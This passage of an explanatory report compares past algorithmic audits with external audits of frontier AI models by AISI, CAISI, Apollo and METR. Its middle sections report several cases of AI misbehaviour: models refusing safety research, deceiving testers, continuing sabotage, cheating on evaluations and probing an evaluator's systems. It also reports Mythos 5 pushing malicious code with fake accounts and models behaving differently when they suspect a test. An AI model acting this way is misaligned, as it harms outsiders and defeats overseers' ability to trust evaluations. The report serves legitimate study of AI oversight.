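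Buyers could switch, at least partly, in all ten cases, so this condition can't explain why only four led to repairs. Agreement on a measure is a little more informative, since it held at least partly in three of the four repairs and three of the other six cases. IBM made its own copy of the Gender Shades test, Meta negotiated numerical targets with the government, and Epic adopted the definition of sepsis that its auditors later used. Where the two sides disagreed about what to measure, as with COMPAS and the legal tools, the vendor could defend its product without changing it. Amazon is the exception, because it rejected the test but later substantially repaired its product.

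Another recurring condition is that somebody with power over the vendor had a reason to care. Hospital staff suffer from false sepsis alerts, and a customer who buys face analysis wants correct answers. An advertiser loses little when Facebook shows a housing ad to too few Black users, and that repair took a lawsuit. Similarly, the patients overlooked by the health-risk score were not the ones paying for it. Pressure from buyers and pressure from the law may substitute for each other, which would explain why only one of the four confirmed repairs involved a regulator or court.

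The other conditions are not clearly connected with repair. Auditors named rival vendors together before the repairs in face analysis, but they also did so in legal research and speech recognition, where no repair is on record. Epic improved even though no rival was named. Private notice gave Microsoft and IBM time to prepare new versions, but it also gave Northpointe time to prepare a rebuttal. The easiest fix was often to remove a feature, as Twitter and HireVue did.

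Ten cases are too few to rank these conditions. Seven conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 128 ways, and the table covers at most ten of them. Changing two or three debatable entries could change which condition ranks first. The sample also includes only well-documented cases, which favours large vendors and famous audits.

A fairer comparison would use audits that were not chosen for their results. Researchers could draw them at random from the 341 that Birhane's team collected and record the conditions for each before retesting the products that still exist. Suppose they retested 80 products, half with an agreed measure and half without. If vendors had repaired 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other, the study would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

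## Do the lessons carry over to frontier models?

Most products in the earlier cases do one job, such as guessing a person's gender from a photograph. Frontier models write software, answer medical questions and work as agents, taking actions on a computer with little supervision. Supporters of public naming expect the same pressure to work on the companies that sell these models. Doubters think outsiders can no longer see the most important faults, or can't safely publish them.

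### What changes for the tester

No benchmark covers everything a frontier model does, so an auditor has to pick a few tasks. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. A vendor may also run previews for partners, versions adapted for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A clean result for its best-known chatbot reveals little about these other systems.

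The models also change quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in late July 2026, and by mid-November Anthropic had reached version 5.2.

Publication is harder too, because testers have to keep some attack methods secret, as in OpenAI's biology bounties. Other testers then can't repeat the attack, and the public has to trust whoever says it no longer works.

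Many tests also need the vendor's help. Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot about voting deadlines, but measuring how much a model could help an attacker requires a version without the usual safeguards, which only the vendor can supply. In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. About two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get new models from OpenAI either. Anthropic's refusal was not permanent, since AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release that autumn. But an evaluator can't promise a re-audit without reliable access to the next model.

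### What government testers found

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies, but they test models under voluntary agreements with vendors, so their work is contracted evaluation.

In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws that could have let an attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but when it combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day, but doesn't mention a retest.

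From May to August 2025, AISI worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased safeguards, model versions with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, change how it enforced its rules, or retrain its filters. AISI then attacked the improved version, and the two repeated the process.

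OpenAI reports that AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing a working attack generally took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. This was a series of re-audits by the people who had found the faults. However, OpenAI doesn't give success rates from before and after, or say how many of the reported faults it fixed.

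Both institutes also tested the filters that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the institutes had access to early versions of the filters, models with and without protection, and the filters' internal scores. The institutes found weaknesses both before and after release, and Anthropic patched some of them. In one case it restructured the system to remove a whole class of weakness instead of blocking a single attack, which would count as a broad repair. It was still working on another weakness when it published the account. Anthropic gives no dates for the repairs and no retest results, although the institutes kept getting newer versions.

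OpenAI and Anthropic published these accounts on the same day, and AISI welcomed them, so the main events are probably not in dispute. But the vendors chose which cases to describe, and a company has little reason to write about a report it ignored. The cases are evidence that private reporting can produce quick repairs, but they can't show how often it does, or whether vendors would respond as well to testers without government backing.

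OpenAI took one day to fix the security flaws CAISI found, while IBM took longer to respond to Gender Shades. The two response times are not comparable, because software companies routinely patch flaws of the kind CAISI found, whereas IBM released a newly trained model.

### Private evaluators and later government tests

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It advised Anthropic not to release that version because the model deceived people so often in the tests. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, the document that describes a new model and its safety tests, and said that it had since fixed a fault in the version Apollo tested. Anthropic was unusually open in publishing the advice, but it did so after deciding that the problem was under control.

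A case involving METR shows how easily an evaluator can get credit for somebody else's work. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes the company had already made. Anthropic was still planning an independent review by METR, so METR's findings can't have caused these changes.

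Anthropic later signed an agreement that gives METR wide access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and METR can extend it only if Anthropic agrees.

AISI has also found a fault that later almost disappeared. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reported that two Claude models often refused to help with AI safety research. AISI later found almost no refusals from Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. It isn't clear that the first result prompted the change, since Anthropic's own researchers and customers would also have wanted a model that helped with such research. Less reassuringly, when AISI placed models in the middle of an attempt at sabotage, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the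 earlier Opus 4.6 and 0 percent for Opus 4.7.

Audits have also found problems that vendors are not known to have fixed. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it tested had tried to cheat on its evaluations. In one misconfigured test that was impossible to solve, a model tried to get into AISI's systems by running code on an outside service. Vendors may have worked on this since, but nobody has published a repeat test that would show an improvement.

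The most serious case began later that month. In August, AISI's *Incident Report* revealed that models had acted against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI had run seven models 122 times in total and found 19 forbidden actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose developer had nothing to do with the test, then used fake accounts to press for approval. Nobody approved the code, and AISI found no real harm.

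AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their cybersecurity safeguards, so the test does not show what ordinary customers would have seen. But it exposed a risk that the Gender Shades auditors never faced, because a face classifier can't attack a third party during a test. One clear change after the incident was to AISI's own cybersecurity tests, where internet access is no longer standard, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

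| Tester and vendor | Kind of fault | Reported change | Who reports it | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, OpenAI | Attackers could take over an agent's session | Fixed within one business day | OpenAI | None reported |
| AISI, OpenAI | Ways round biological safeguards | Several fixes during testing | OpenAI, citing AISI | Yes, repeatedly |
| CAISI and AISI, Anthropic | Ways round safety filters | Patches and a redesign | Anthropic | Further access, no results given |
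| Apollo Research, Anthropic | Deception | Fixed before release | Anthropic | Not known |
| AISI, Anthropic | Refusing to help with safety research | Almost no refusals | AISI | Yes, on later models |
| AISI, several vendors | Cheating on tests | None known | Nobody | Not known |
| AISI, Anthropic | Attacks on outsiders during a test | Much rarer in newer models | AISI and Anthropic | Yes, on newer models |

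### When a model suspects a test

On 23 October 2026, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the Mythos 5 incident. Both found far less of the same behaviour in newer models (last row of the table), but they differ on the reason. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI (2026) could not rule out that the newer models behaved cautiously because they recognised a test.

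This possibility undermines the logic of a re-audit. Suppose a model attacks outsiders in 10 percent of runs when it believes the situation is real, and in 1 percent when it suspects a test. The old version suspects a test in 20 percent of runs, so the auditor records attacks in 8.2 percent. The new version behaves the same way in each situation but suspects a test in 90 percent of runs, so the recorded rate falls to 1.9 percent. The auditor would report that the vendor had eliminated more than three quarters of the attacks, although the model would be just as dangerous in real use.

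Frontier models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. A Chinese news report on its findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model that considers this may not conclude that it is being evaluated, and even if it does, it can still behave normally.

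Anthropic's own measure comes closer to what an auditor needs. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases in which the model treats the situation as a test and this affects a real choice it makes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Mythos 5.2 reached this threshold in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The post objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

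The direction matters because suspicion could also make a model look worse. A model that thinks it is playing a harmless game may attack more freely than it would in real use. In the incidents Anthropic reported in July, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access.

Auditors can make a test look more like ordinary work. Souly's team built a simulated workplace, and the models they tested couldn't reliably distinguish its records from records of real use. But a newer model may recognise a test that its predecessor did not. Auditors can also alter a model's internal state so that it no longer recognises that it is being tested, and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to the model's internals to do this, and warns that without it they may soon be unable to verify important safety claims.

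An external auditor with a customer account can't do this, but has the advantage that ordinary requests give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. Test awareness also matters less for some faults, since a chatbot that doesn't know a registration deadline can't produce the right date even if it suspects a test. Test awareness matters most for deception, sabotage and other behaviour that the model could avoid, which is also what evaluators of frontier models worry about most.

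### A proposal to audit the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes much deeper access. Its auditors would examine a company's models and filters, its computing hardware, and how it makes safety decisions. They would include hardware because records of computing use might reveal a dangerous model that the company trained or used but never announced. The auditors would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

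The paper defines four levels of assurance, which indicate how much a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion. Higher levels require more time and access, and less trust in what the company says.

| Level | Time | What the auditors can use | What they could still miss | When the paper expects it to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions, the models' written reasoning, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Already in January 2026 |
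| 2, moderate | Several months | Samples of training records, full safety arguments, staff interviews | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and relevant records, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

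The paper loosely estimates that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. It recommends level 1 for all frontier models and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits. METR's newer agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents has some features of level 2, such as confidential interviews with staff, but it covers particular events rather than the whole company.

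At the higher levels, a conclusion would come with conditions, such as the model version and the filters in use, and would lapse if these changed. Continuous monitoring would detect the changes, which would help with drift. The paper found, however, that in December 2025 outside assessments were still one-off, and that companies often updated their systems without letting the evaluators look again.

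To keep auditors independent, the paper would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, limit how much an auditing firm depends on one client, and prohibit payment that depends on the result. According to the paper, these rules are not enough, because an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. It calls for urgent research on ways to pay auditors that don't rely on the company under audit. Its contributors include people at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could get more work if companies adopted its proposals. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the paper's cost estimates and timetable.

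The proposal is weaker on publication, at least for anyone who wants to know whether audits change what vendors do. The company's board and executives would get the full report, and in some cases regulators would too. The public would get a summary of the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. The company could also repair faults before publication, which is good for users, but a reader of the summary might never learn which faults the auditors found or which ones the company left unrepaired. As with bug bounties, publishing a count of faults found, fixed and retested would solve most of this.

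### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check them. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

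Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced their emissions. Because the researchers chose at random which plants would use the new system, it almost certainly caused both changes.

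The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from no longer letting plants choose and pay their auditors, and how much came from the repeat measurements. The plants also faced a legal limit on pollution and a regulator that could punish them for exceeding it. Without those, more honest reports might have achieved little.

Frontier AI has no agreed limit on deception comparable to a limit on smoke. Few organisations are qualified to test for deception, so random assignment would mean choosing from a short list. A central fund and repeat tests by a second team would be easier to copy. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests something similar to the repeat tests, in which a public body could have another auditor redo part of an audit with the same access.

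### What the rules require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to requiring outside tests. Vendors can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. They send detailed reports to the EU's AI Office but don't have to publish more than summaries. Even summaries are required only where the public needs them to assess or reduce the risks.

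California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. The report must state how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing those risks, so a company can comply by stating that it used none.

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the government's testers have to examine or whether vendors have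 to respond.

Neither the EU code nor SB 53 requires vendors to publish the faults that outsiders found and what happened to them. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that most existing rules only require a company to have a safety policy, so they contain few standards a model could fail. According to the paper, SB 53 also doesn't cover social harms such as emotional dependence and help with self-harm, so it would not apply to the missing crisis hotlines in ChatGPT for Teens.

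### The earlier conditions, applied to frontier models

The conditions in the earlier comparison of ten cases hold only in part for frontier models.

| Condition | Does it hold? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals named together | Partly | Public scorecards and accuracy tests name many vendors, but a test under one vendor's contract may cover only that vendor |
| Agreed measure | Partly | People can agree on a wrong voting deadline, but much less on how to measure deception |
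| Cheap known fix | Partly | Engineers can patch some security flaws in a day, but nobody knows how to remove unwanted behaviour reliably |
| Buyers able to switch | Mostly | Several vendors sell comparable models, though changing a complex system takes work |
| Regulator or court involved | Partly | Disclosure is compulsory in places, but repair of a particular fault rarely is |
| Notice before publication | Usually | Contracted evaluators report to the vendor first, while journalists may give little notice |
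| Re-audit | Partly | Evaluators return, but often to a different model with a different test |

Published audits are therefore most likely to lead to changes when the faults resemble those in the earlier cases. A business that uses an AI agent doesn't want attackers to hijack the agent, can test for the problem and can buy from another vendor. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to quickly fix the faults CAISI found, with or without publicity. Traditional external audits can also find wrong answers about news or elections, because anyone can check the answers from an ordinary account.

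The outlook is worse for faults that mainly hurt people who aren't customers. The developer who received malicious code from Mythos 5 had no part in the test, and switching vendors would not have protected them. Victims of a biological attack would be in the same position. Vendors may fix such faults only under legal pressure, as Facebook did with its housing ads.
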